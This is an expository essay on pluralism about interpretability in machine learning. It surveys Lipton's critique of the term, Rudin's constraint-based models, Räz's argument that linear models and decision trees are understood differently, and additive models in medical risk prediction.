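# Pluralism about interpretability in machine learning

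## What does it mean to call a machine-learning model interpretable?

In machine learning, interpretability is, as a first approximation, the degree to which people can understand a model. Practitioners call a short decision tree interpretable and a large neural network a black box, and hardly anyone disputes either verdict. It is harder to say which property the tree has and the network lacks, and whether that property makes other models interpretable too. Pluralists about interpretability answer that people understand different kinds of model by different means, and that one can state each of those means clearly, though others reject this view.

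### Models and the functions they compute

Most of the debate concerns supervised learning, in which a computer learns to predict from examples labelled with the right answer. The philosopher Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses the example of a bank that wants to estimate the risk of a loan. The bank has records of past applicants' income, date of birth and home address, and it knows who repaid. If *x*ᵢ stands for the facts about past applicant *i* and *y*ᵢ for the outcome, a learning algorithm looks for a function *f* whose predictions *f*(*x*ᵢ) are close to the *y*ᵢ. A "loss function" measures how far off the predictions are. The result is the predictor function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained model computes.

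Developers limit the search for a function to a model class, which is a set of models that share the same form but can differ in certain numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant, so that *f*(*X*) = β + *w*₁*X*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*X*ₙ, where the constant β and the weights *w* are parameters. With two inputs, its graph is a plane. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (is income above 30,000?) and gives the same prediction to every case that reaches the same endpoint. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs a simple function of that sum. In the perceptron of 1958, a simple early version, the output unit returns one if the sum passes a threshold and zero if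 it does not.

The developers can read every parameter in all three cases, so secrecy does not explain why the models are black boxes. In a survey of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, note that scientists who know all the parameters of a deep network (one with many layers) still do not understand it, because the units interact in too many ways for anyone to match their activity to recognisable properties of the data. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, adds that if a network is small enough, a patient person could trace how every unit responds to a new image and predict how the network will classify it. That person would still not know why the network gets images right, or how much each unit contributed.

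### What there is to understand

"Understanding the model" can mean several projects. One person wants to know the predictor function, meaning which applicants get which scores. Another wants to know the steps the system takes to get from application to score. A third wants to know how training on the bank's records produced this model rather than another. A fourth wants only to use the model to learn about something outside it, such as why people default on loans.

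A person can know which outputs a model gives without knowing which features of the input it relies on. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell photographs of enemy tanks from photographs of friendly ones. It sorted the pictures correctly, but the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting by weather. Someone who knew only which label each photograph got would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

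A separate dispute is whether one must understand a model to learn about the world with it. According to Beisbart and Räz's summary, Emily Sullivan holds that uncertainty about the link between model and world is what limits scientists. On this view, a poorly understood network for spotting melanoma can still teach doctors about melanoma if there is good evidence for that link. Räz and Beisbart have argued against Sullivan elsewhere.

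Definitions of interpretability often describe one of these projects and largely overlook the others. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties the word to a model's structural and mechanistic inner workings, but also to whether outsiders can query the model and whether its developers have released the code. Research on mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks by finding the internal parts and causal steps behind their behaviour, also focuses on these inner workings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim as finding the structures that cause a prediction, whereas most machine-learning research aims only at the prediction. By contrast, the definition in *GFGE* (2026) depends on the observer and covers nearly everything. It defines interpretability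 as the degree to which someone can derive a meaningful understanding from an event, a representation, a model or an account.

The philosopher Tim Räz, by contrast, takes a narrow view. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, focuses on "functional interpretability", or how well people can grasp the whole predictor function of a trained model. He sets aside training, the fit between model and world, and the model's inner workings except where they help people grasp the function. Räz gives two reasons to care about functional interpretability. Supervised learning exists to make predictions, so a person who does not know what a model predicts does not understand it, whatever else they know. Also, the people a model affects encounter it through its predictions and may never see its code.

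### Questions and kinds of transparency

Zednik sorts the projects by the questions they address, with a scheme borrowed from David Marr, who used it to explain vision. To explain *what* the system is doing, one describes the function from inputs to outputs. To explain *why* it does that, in Zednik's somewhat special sense, one connects the function to regularities in the world, such as the relation between low income and default. Explaining *how* it does it requires the intermediate states and steps, and the question of *where* it happens is about hardware.

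Different people ask different questions about a system that a bank uses to assess loan applicants. The teller who enters the data mostly asks *what* questions, such as whether the date of birth starts with the year. The back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A regulator wants to know whether the system has learned to link a foreign place of birth with default, and a rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted. Zednik classes these last three as *why* questions and notes the odd consequence that answering them means looking at the world outside the system rather than at its inner workings. *How* questions matter mainly to the engineers who must repair the system. *Where* questions can matter to applicants as well as engineers, since an applicant may want to know in which country, and so under which law, the bank keeps the data.

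This rests on a definition from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Opacity therefore always depends partly on the person, so the same loan model can be opaque to one person but not to another.

Creel, writing mainly about computer programs in science, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one actual run, on its particular machine and data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the other two. For example, cosmologists found errors in code their field had been using only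 because they ran the same model in two standard software packages and the results did not match. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, which studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal.

Räz describes functional interpretability as a variety of Creel's functional transparency and also as an answer to Zednik's *what* question. It fits Zednik's question well, but it fits Creel's concept only loosely, despite the shared word "functional". Creel means knowledge of the algorithm, whereas Räz explicitly wants only the relation between inputs and outputs, and many algorithms compute the same relation.

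### Global and local

Understanding of a model can be global, covering all of its behaviour, or local, covering one prediction or a small region of inputs. If a decision tree rejects an applicant, the applicant can understand that decision locally by following only the answers that led to it. Understanding the tree globally requires knowing how it treats all applicants.

Local understanding does not easily add up to global understanding. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has proposed that a model is transparent if a person can step through the calculation of a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that, on one reading, this makes transparency a matter of luck, because a huge program would count as transparent if a single path through it happened to be short, such as the path that leads straight to an error message.

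Many of the best-known tools are local, meaning that they explain single predictions, and post-hoc, meaning that they draw information from a model after training and need not show how it works. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests an opaque model on inputs close to one case and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction into a contribution from each input, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. A doctor whose diagnostic system reports only "flu" can use LIME to see which symptoms weighed most for this patient. As Zednik warns, such an approximation holds for a limited range of inputs and may misrepresent the model even there. Räz prefers global understanding to a local explanation when both are available and the models are equally accurate.

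### How to tell whether someone has grasped a model

If interpretability is a matter of understanding, we need some way to tell whether people understand a model or only feel that they do. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, cite psychological studies in which people overrate the depth and detail of what they understand. Models that look simple can also give people a false sense of understanding. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) suggests that people perceive a model as more interpretable when they feel that they could code it by hand, but adds that this feeling need not amount to true understanding.

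Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat understanding something as the ability to make correct what-if inferences about it. The more of these inferences a person gets right, and the more precisely, the more the person understands. Suppose a linear loan model lowers its risk score by 0.004 for every extra thousand of income. Someone who understands this can infer that an applicant with 10,000 more in income would score 0.04 lower, and an examiner can test that understanding by checking the answer against the model.

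A second account comes from the philosophers of science de Regt and Dieks (2003). In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, they argue that a theory's intelligibility depends on context, so a theory can become intelligible over time. De Regt's later book gives a criterion for the physical sciences, which its review, *Understanding Scientific Understanding in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, reproduces: a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. Applied to the loan model, the test is whether someone can say, without arithmetic, that richer applicants get lower scores and that nothing else about them changes this. The reviewer observes that de Regt offers the criterion only as a sufficient condition, so theories may also become intelligible in other ways.

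Räz uses both tests, and there is good reason not to rely on the first alone. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count pen, paper and computers as part of the reasoner, so that what understands is the scientist together with the tools. This works well for understanding a city or a gas, but less well when the thing to be understood is itself a program. Anyone with a neural network on a laptop can answer any single what-if question about the predictor function with perfect accuracy by changing an input and running the network again. Few people would say that the laptop's owner has grasped the function. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski do ask for more in the case of models, such as the ability to adapt a model to new situations and to foresee which ingredients will fit together, but the ban on exact calculation deals with the laptop case more directly.

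### Three positions and three questions

Pluralism is the view that people reach interpretability by different means for different model classes or purposes, and that each can be stated clearly. Räz defends it using simple models, arguing that people understand a linear model through the form of its equation and a decision tree through the way it divides up the inputs. Monism is the view that one definition or one measure covers every model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues for a single formal definition, against the position, which it attributes to Murphy (2023), that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) more modestly offers a formal definition that, "though not universal", is meant to cover the existing informal ones. Scepticism is the view that the word is too unclear to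 use, or that nobody should pursue interpretability as a goal in itself. Lipton, who finds several distinct ideas under the one word, is usually cited for the first claim, and the philosopher Maya Krishnan for the second.

These camps misunderstand each other partly because they conflate three questions: whether "interpretable" has one meaning, whether there is only one way to reach understanding, and whether that understanding is valuable in itself.

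What "interpretable" means is a separate question from how people come to understand a model. Räz's slogan is that a highly interpretable model is one that people understand to a high degree, which looks very much like one meaning for all models. The variety is in how people reach that understanding. A monist could accept all of this and say that nobody ever denied it. The two sides disagree only if the monist makes the stronger claim that one formal definition or one scale settles how interpretable any given model is. The pluralist has to show that differences in how people understand models bring differences in what "interpretable" means from one model class to the next. Räz does draw that conclusion, but it requires an argument beyond the observation that people understand models in different ways.

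Pluralism is also trivial if it rests only on people wanting to understand different things. The engineer and the rejected applicant naturally need different explanations, since they ask different questions about the same system. Räz removes this source of variety by narrowing the target of understanding to the whole predictor function of a trained model. If people still need different means to grasp that same function, monists have an objection to answer. Differences in purpose also do not make interpretability a matter of taste. Beisbart and Räz hold that people may weigh its aspects differently, but that whether someone has properly addressed a given aspect is an objective fact.

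Whether interpretability is valuable is a separate question from what the word means. Krishnan argues that the ends interpretability serves, such as justifying a model's use or finding bias in it, can be described without mentioning interpretability, and that people should pursue those ends directly. Beisbart and Räz think this argument is too quick, because understanding may be valuable in itself or, like money, useful for many purposes. Neither position depends on the word having one meaning. Someone could find the definition clear and still agree with Krishnan, and someone who thinks the word is hopelessly unclear may still care a great deal about how the bank's model treats applicants born abroad.

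## Is the word "interpretability" too unclear to be useful?

People complained about the word long before the current generation of neural networks. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Kodratoff called the concept ill-defined in 1994 and asked researchers in universities and industry to find objective definitions. The paper says little has changed since, and lists words that authors use for roughly the same thing, including "comprehensibility", "plausibility" and "justifiability".

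People now cite Zachary Lipton's version of this complaint. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observes that researchers often call their models interpretable but rarely say what they mean. They may share a definition that nobody has written down, or the term may be ill-defined, in which case claims about which models are interpretable only look scientific. Lipton surveys the literature to find out. The reasoning seems to be that if researchers shared a definition, they would want interpretability for similar reasons and look for it in similar properties. Lipton finds that they do neither, and concludes that the term is ill-defined and covers several distinct ideas.

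### What people want from it

Developers can score a model using only its predictions and the right answers. So anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out, usually something hard to write as a formula. For example, a hiring algorithm should pick productive people, but it should also be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics.

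Lipton finds five such aims. One is trust, which many authors want from interpretability. If trust only means confidence that the model is accurate, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. Trust may instead mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs only where people would err too, relying on it is no worse than relying on them.

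Other authors hope to find causes by interpreting models. A regression may show that smoking is associated with lung cancer, and interpreting it may suggest hypotheses to test. But supervised models learn associations, and some unobserved factor may cause both.

Another aim is transferability, the ability to keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, presumably because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might have treated them less aggressively, and the prediction would have failed. Credit scores have a similar weakness. The American company FICO reported in 2011 that it trained its scoring models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, partly for interpretability.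 Yet a borrower can improve their debt ratio just by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before.

The last two aims are informativeness and fairness. A diagnostic model that shows a doctor similar past cases is informative even if its workings are hidden. Fairness matters when courts use software to predict reoffending, because people cannot tell from an accuracy figure whether the software discriminates by race. Lipton adds that people can contest a decision only if the explanation contains claims that someone could show to be false.

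No single property of a model serves all five aims. For example, *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that knowing exactly how a model uses harmless-looking inputs does not show that the model is fair, because those inputs may be related to sensitive ones in unknown ways. A lender may know how much weight a model gives to home address without knowing how closely address correlates with ethnicity.

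Still, different aims are weak evidence that a word lacks a clear meaning. People buy maps to find their way, settle boundary disputes and decorate walls, but that doesn't make "map" ill-defined. Lipton's argument depends more on the other finding, that authors look for interpretability in different properties.

### What people call interpretable

Lipton sorts these properties into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from the model after training.

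A model has *simulatability* if a person can take in all of it at once. In practice, that means being able to work through a prediction in reasonable time, the test that Creel objected to. These are different tests, since a model can be large while each calculation is short. A decision tree that asks every applicant ten questions can contain 1,023 different questions, so any one result is easy to work out but the whole tree is not easy to take in. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate a minute from most of a day. A big enough tree or linear model fails, so Lipton denies that either is interpretable by nature.

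*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one question in a medical decision tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Models fail this test if their inputs are anonymous, or if developers have combined and transformed them until they no longer stand for anything familiar. Lipton also warns against trusting these explanations. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those inputs, the weight may be positive because frail people are more likely to be vaccinated.

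*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote that researchers did not understand how the training procedure for deep networks worked and could not guarantee in advance that it would work on a new problem.

Lipton lists four forms of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example. For text, Krening and colleagues trained one system to choose actions in a game and another to put its strategy into words. The second system learned to match what human players had said, so its explanations can be plausible without describing the first system's decisions. For visualisation, Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images to excite chosen units of a network, and dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the network had learned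 from so many animal pictures. A saliency map is a local explanation, highlighting the pixels that would most influence the output if they changed, but moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. An explanation by example might be that the model calls a tumour malignant because, by the network's internal measure, it resembles certain other tumours. The 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that researchers have mostly avoided the question of what makes such explanations correct, and sometimes just ask people which they prefer.

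Lipton uses these distinctions to challenge the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Which of the two is more interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means.

| Meaning of "interpretable" | Which comes out ahead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability, few inputs | Linear model | A person can do the whole sum by hand |
| Simulatability, thousands of inputs | Possibly a compact neural network | It involves less calculation than the huge linear model |
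| Decomposability, familiar inputs | Linear model | Each weight gives the strength of one familiar input |
| Decomposability, heavily engineered inputs | Deep network, as far as the inputs go | It can work from raw data that people recognise |
| Algorithmic transparency | Linear model | Training provably reaches a unique solution |
| Some post-hoc explanations | Deep network | People can visualise or put into words what it has learned |

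The rows on simulatability are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ranking changes only when one compares a large linear model with a small network. Räz replies that all models become harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows, so this weakness is not specific to linear models.

Räz also sets aside the problem of engineered inputs, arguing that it concerns the relation between model and world. This dismissal seems too quick, because a bank could turn income and debts into fifty obscure ratios and feed them to a linear model. An applicant cares about how income and debts determine the score, and a simple last step does not make that easy to grasp. In clinical data studied by Lipton and co-workers, linear models approached the performance of recurrent networks, which are built for sequences, only with inputs that people could no longer easily read.

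### Are people interpretable?

A year later, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) criticized both sides of the debate. The title comes from an imagined researcher who wants interpretable models because doctors reject a bare verdict from a neural network. Lipton objects that researchers seldom ask doctors what they want. Lipton also argues that no technique can meet some demands. For example, if people insist that whoever decides on loans must understand what a loan is, no explanation can make a supervised model acceptable. Researchers also blame neural networks for faults that linear models share, such as failing to tell essential correlations from spurious ones.

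Lipton rejects a common argument for dismissing interpretability altogether, which is that human decisions are opaque too and society accepts them anyway. He replies that a conference speaker can explain why they submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California, and that hardly anyone who doubts human explanations has stopped asking for them. This shows that such explanations are worth having, but not that they accurately report how people decide. Lipton had warned in 2016 that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another, citing admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" disguised racial or gender discrimination.

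Lipton then asks the same question about a linear model and a person. The linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple. It needs an added technique to produce reasons in words, and it cannot show what in the world its predictions depend on. For a person the answers are nearly the opposite. This comparison is better evidence that "interpretability" has several meanings than the comparison with deep networks, because no change in size or inputs would make the answers agree.

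### From many meanings to none

The lack of one agreed definition does not make "interpretability" ill-defined. Lipton starts with a choice between one agreed definition and an ill-defined term, but authors may use the word in several senses, each of them clear enough. "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and nobody thinks the word defective, though a contract that left the intended sense unclear would be a bad one.

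Calling a word "ill-defined" can mean three different things. An ambiguous word has several meanings, and the speaker can fix the problem by choosing one. A context-dependent word has one meaning that is incomplete until the circumstances fill it in, as "reasonable time" depends on who is doing the calculation. A word without a definition has a more serious problem, because neither the speaker's choice nor the circumstances settle whether a claim that uses it is true.

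People can easily mistake dependence on context for a lack of definition. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) discusses a proposal by Kim and colleagues that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. In image recognition this is clear, because everyone assumes that the user relies on human eyesight. Outside that setting it meets the laptop problem, since anyone with a copy of a neural network would pass. The definition was fine where Kim and colleagues used it and failed when others stretched it to cover everything. (The 2024 paper goes on to argue for one precise meaning after all, based on the simplicity of a model's assumptions.)

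Lipton mostly found that the word is ambiguous, and that its meaning depends somewhat on context. A proof can settle whether training has a unique solution, and a timed test can settle whether a given person can work through a model in ten minutes. Decomposability is vaguer, since people differ in what they find intuitive. The charge that interpretability has no definition fits post-hoc explanations best, although Lipton presses it least there, because a claim to have explained a prediction means little if nobody can say what would make the explanation wrong.

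Lipton's own recommendations suit this reading, and a pluralist can accept them. Any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. An author who claims transparency can then demonstrate it directly, and one who offers post-hoc explanations should state an objective and give evidence of meeting it. In 2017 Lipton goes further, urging researchers to "move past the word" and decide which definitions matter. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, are milder. They class "interpretability" among what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which carry many meanings. Such a word may reflect an overarching concept and can usefully name a field, but in technical arguments it lets people who seem to be debating each other talk about different things.

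Räz replies to Lipton that having a variety of means does not make interpretability ill-defined if one can spell out what people understand in each case. This answers only part of Lipton's objection, because Räz considers different ways of understanding one thing, the predictor function, while Lipton also points out that people want to understand different things. Räz can be clear about each case largely by first fixing a specific definition, as Lipton advises. A scientist who wants to find causes or a regulator who wants to check for fairness may need something that this definition leaves out.

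### Interpretability as a constraint

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that there is no general definition and builds interpretable models anyway. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that interpretability is specific to a domain, so there cannot be an all-purpose definition. Developers can still write the local meaning into the training problem. For models made of logical rules, Rudin looks for the model *f* that minimises

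(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*),

where the size may be the number of rules in a list or of endpoints in a tree. If λ is 0.01, a model gains an extra rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm of this type produced three short rules, using age, sex and earlier offences, that predict whether someone will face arrest within two years. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors.

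Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the general form. Developers minimise

(1/*n*) Σᵢ Loss(*f*, *z*ᵢ) + *C* × InterpretabilityPenalty(*f*), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(*f*),

where the *z*ᵢ are the *n* training examples and *C* sets how much accuracy to trade for a lower penalty. They choose the penalty and the constraint to suit the domain. For a table of loan applicants, the penalty might count the inputs that the model uses. For photographs that would be absurd, since a classifier that looked at only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues compare this with measures of predictive performance. There are dozens, developers pick the ones that suit the problem, and nobody could write a complete list.

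The comparison is good, but it also supports Lipton's complaint. Researchers report accuracy or precision by name and with a number, and a paper that claimed only that its model "performs well" would not convince many readers. The penalty is also only a stand-in for interpretability. Rudin and colleagues admit that a model that solves the training problem may still not be interpretable enough to use, and that developers may have to refine their definition several times with domain experts. Anyone who rejects a low-penalty model because people cannot understand it is using another standard. Presumably that standard is the human understanding in Rudin and colleagues' general definition, which describes an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints so that people can understand it more easily.

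Rudin does not count post-hoc explanation as interpretability. Such an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the black box, and it must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched everywhere nobody would need the original. Even a close imitation can mislead. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model that imitates a predictor of reoffending might use race even though the predictor does not. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, one such predictor.

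The lack of a definition also hampers the dispute about accuracy, because nobody can measure a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without defining interpretability. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power for transparency without good reason. Rudin answers that for structured data with meaningful inputs there is often no significant loss, and criticizes a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises. The chart's axes have no units, and it is not based on data.

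### Has the disagreement narrowed?

Several papers now define the word, as Lipton asked, but their definitions differ. Most of these papers are about the word itself, so they are poor evidence of what other authors do.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its link with scientific knowledge. By this definition, Newton's law is equally interpretable whatever the strength of gravity. Astronomers' formulas for the density of dark matter haloes are also interpretable, since the role of each parameter is clear, but they are not fully explainable, because nobody can say why they have the shape they do. This distinction is usable, but NIST (2021), the American standards agency, had defined the terms almost the other way round, with interpretation relating a model's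 output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals and values. If a bank employee learns which scores mean a high risk, that is interpretation by NIST's definition but closer to explainability by the physicists'.

Notions of interpretability also differ on whether secrecy matters. The physicists rank proprietary models as the least interpretable because outsiders cannot inspect them. Rudin also calls COMPAS a black box, but adds that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owners published it. Räz's narrower notion concerns how well people can grasp the function, and keeping a function secret does not make it more complicated.

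The physicists call it an open question whether their definitions are good. Because the designer or user decides what counts as interpretable, they also ask readers not to treat their ranking of models as definitive. *GFGE*, published in October 2026, still finds three rival views of how interpretability and explainability are related. Some authors make interpretability a precondition of explainability, others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse, and a third group uses the words interchangeably.

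Newer research on neural networks has the same trouble with its vocabulary. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes disputes over the words "mechanistic", "feature" and "illusion". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a technical definition that limits mechanistic interpretability to explanations that trace causes inside the network and that evidence could refute. This definition excludes work that explains networks through human concepts, though the paper does not call that work useless.

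## Do people understand linear models and decision trees in the same way?

Räz argues that people understand linear models and decision trees in different ways, even when all they want to know is the predictor function. Räz starts with these models, which machine-learning researchers generally regard as highly interpretable, while most philosophers who write about interpretability start with neural networks and ask what they lack. If interpretability is a single property, whatever makes a linear model easy to understand should also make a small tree easy to understand, but Räz argues that it doesn't.

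### One formula and one tree

In the linear model *f* = 20 + 2*a* + 5*b*, raising *b* by one always adds 5 to the prediction, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. At *a* = 30, raising *b* from 2 to 3 takes the prediction from 90 to 95. At *a* = 50, the same change takes it from 130 to 135.

Räz lists four properties that make a linear model easy to grasp. Its graph is a plane, which is easy to draw. Each weight measures how strongly its input counts. The model is additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate contributions from each input. Finally, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. Only linear models have this last property, if constant functions count as linear.

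A person can therefore work outward from any one point. Suppose someone knows that the model is linear and sees three predictions: 90 at *a* = 30 and *b* = 2, then 92 when *a* rises by one, and 95 when *b* rises by one instead. The weights must be 2 and 5, so the constant is 90 − 60 − 10 = 20. With *n* inputs, *n* + 1 well-chosen predictions are enough to recover the whole model. Someone who saw the same three predictions without knowing that the model was linear could infer nothing about *a* = 50. This is why Räz says that people grasp linear models through the form of the equation, a route that philosophers have mostly overlooked in their accounts of understanding.

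Suppose a decision tree predicts 100 when *a* is at most 40. When *a* is above 40, it predicts 150 if *b* is at most 2 and 220 otherwise. Raising *b* from 2 to 3 adds nothing at *a* = 30 but adds 70 at *a* = 50. The effect of *b* depends on *a*, which is called an interaction. Someone who started at *a* = 30 and tried small changes would get 100 every time, however many they tried, and could easily conclude that the function is constant.

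A person has to begin instead with the partition, which is how the tree divides up all possible inputs. Here it consists of three rectangles. One contains every input with *a* up to 40, and the other two divide the rest at *b* = 2. The person can use the three predictions to understand the whole function only after grasping this partition. Räz calls this grasping a function top-down, whereas one grasps a linear function bottom-up.

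A decision tree's rectangles are easy to describe because of how the tree is trained. The algorithm tries every input and every cutting point in the data, keeps the cut that most reduces the error, and repeats this inside each piece. It then merges pieces until the tree reaches a chosen balance between size and accuracy. Since every cut divides one region in two, each region can be described simply by listing the yes-or-no answers that lead to it. Other partitions into rectangles may not have such a simple description. For example, no sequence of these cuts can produce four rectangles arranged like a pinwheel around a fifth.

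Räz tries the obvious mathematical properties that might still cover both models. A highly interpretable function need not be linear, smooth or continuous, since the tree's prediction jumps as *a* passes 40. It need not be monotone either, that is, always rising or always falling as an input rises. The example tree is monotone, but if the prediction in its first region were 180 instead of 100, raising *a* past 40 would lower the prediction for some cases and raise it for others, and the tree would be no harder to follow. The two families share only the constant functions, which result from setting every weight in a linear model to zero or making no cuts in a tree. Räz therefore concludes that linear models and trees belong to two paradigms of interpretability.

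Räz overstates one difference between linear models and decision trees when he writes that linear models intrinsically do not overfit, meaning that they do not match accidents of the training data that will not recur in new cases. A large enough tree can match any training data exactly, so he considers trees interpretable only while they are small. But a linear model with 99 inputs has 100 parameters and can generally match 100 training cases exactly, accidents included. Elsewhere in the paper, Räz says more carefully that linear models don't overfit to the same extent, and he recommends methods that set many of the weights to zero when there are many inputs. A smaller difference remains, which is that a linear model cannot grow once the developers have fixed its inputs, while a tree can keep splitting until it runs out of data.

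### Sums of curves

Räz next asks what happens to interpretability when the models become more general. One way to generalise a linear model is to replace each weighted input by a curve. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced models of the form

*f*(*X*) = α + *f*₁(*X*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*X*ₙ),

where each *f*ᵢ can be almost any smooth function of its one input. These models are still additive, so raising *b* from 2 to 3 has the same effect whatever *a* is. It need not have the same effect as raising *b* from 7 to 8, however, so a single point no longer tells a person how the function behaves elsewhere. The person needs the whole curve for *b*, but does not need to look at any other input at the same time.

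A procedure called backfitting finds the curves. It starts with a guess for each one, such as a flat line. To update the curve for the first input, it subtracts the contributions of all the other curves from the outcomes in the training data and fits a smooth curve to what remains. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, using the latest curves, and repeats the cycle until the curves hardly change. To understand the result, a person first sees from the equation that the contributions are added together, and then looks at the plots of the curves one by one.

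The best-known use of such plots concerns the pneumonia patients in Lipton's example. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A system that learned rules from the data concluded that asthma lowers the risk, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers also trained neural networks, which were more accurate. On one dataset the networks had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but they could not tell what else it had learned. It might, for instance, have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women had also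 received more aggressive care.

In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with additive models. They used records of 14,199 patients, each described by 46 inputs, and tested on 4,352 of them. The scores were closer together on this dataset:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many trees combined) | 0.846 |
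| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairwise interactions | 0.858 |

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in its own plot. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert can delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspect the same cause. The curve for age is flat up to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then steeply until 90. The plot for heart rate revealed an oddity in the records. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had one between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

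The rules and the logistic regression had already revealed the asthma problem, so curves were not needed to find it. Nor could the curve show that the pattern was dangerous, because recognizing this took knowledge of how hospitals treat people with asthma and of what the model was for. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. This fits Räz's view that functional interpretability is necessary but not sufficient for fully understanding a model.

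Räz leaves one complication to a footnote. The contributions in the pneumonia model add up to a risk score, which a fixed formula then converts into a probability. Raising the score from −3 to −2 raises the probability of death from about 5% to 12%, while raising it from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%. So a condition that adds one point to the score can add 7 percentage points for one patient and 23 for another, depending on their other inputs, which is an interaction. If the predictor function is the mapping from patients to probabilities, the model is not additive. People understand it through the risk score, which is additive. The problem is mild, because the conversion is the same for everyone and a single extra curve shows it, but it suggests that functional interpretability depends on more of the model's inner workings than Räz's definition implies.

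### Hinges and products

Additive models exclude interactions by design, while multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) allow a few. Friedman (1990), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, developed the method by modifying decision trees to fix what he saw as two serious faults. Their predictions jump at the edges of regions, which makes them less accurate when the true relation is continuous. They are also bad at approximating functions with few interactions, including linear ones, because every cut replaces a term with two terms that usually involve one more input. The example tree cuts on *a* first, so it can't include a term for *b* alone.

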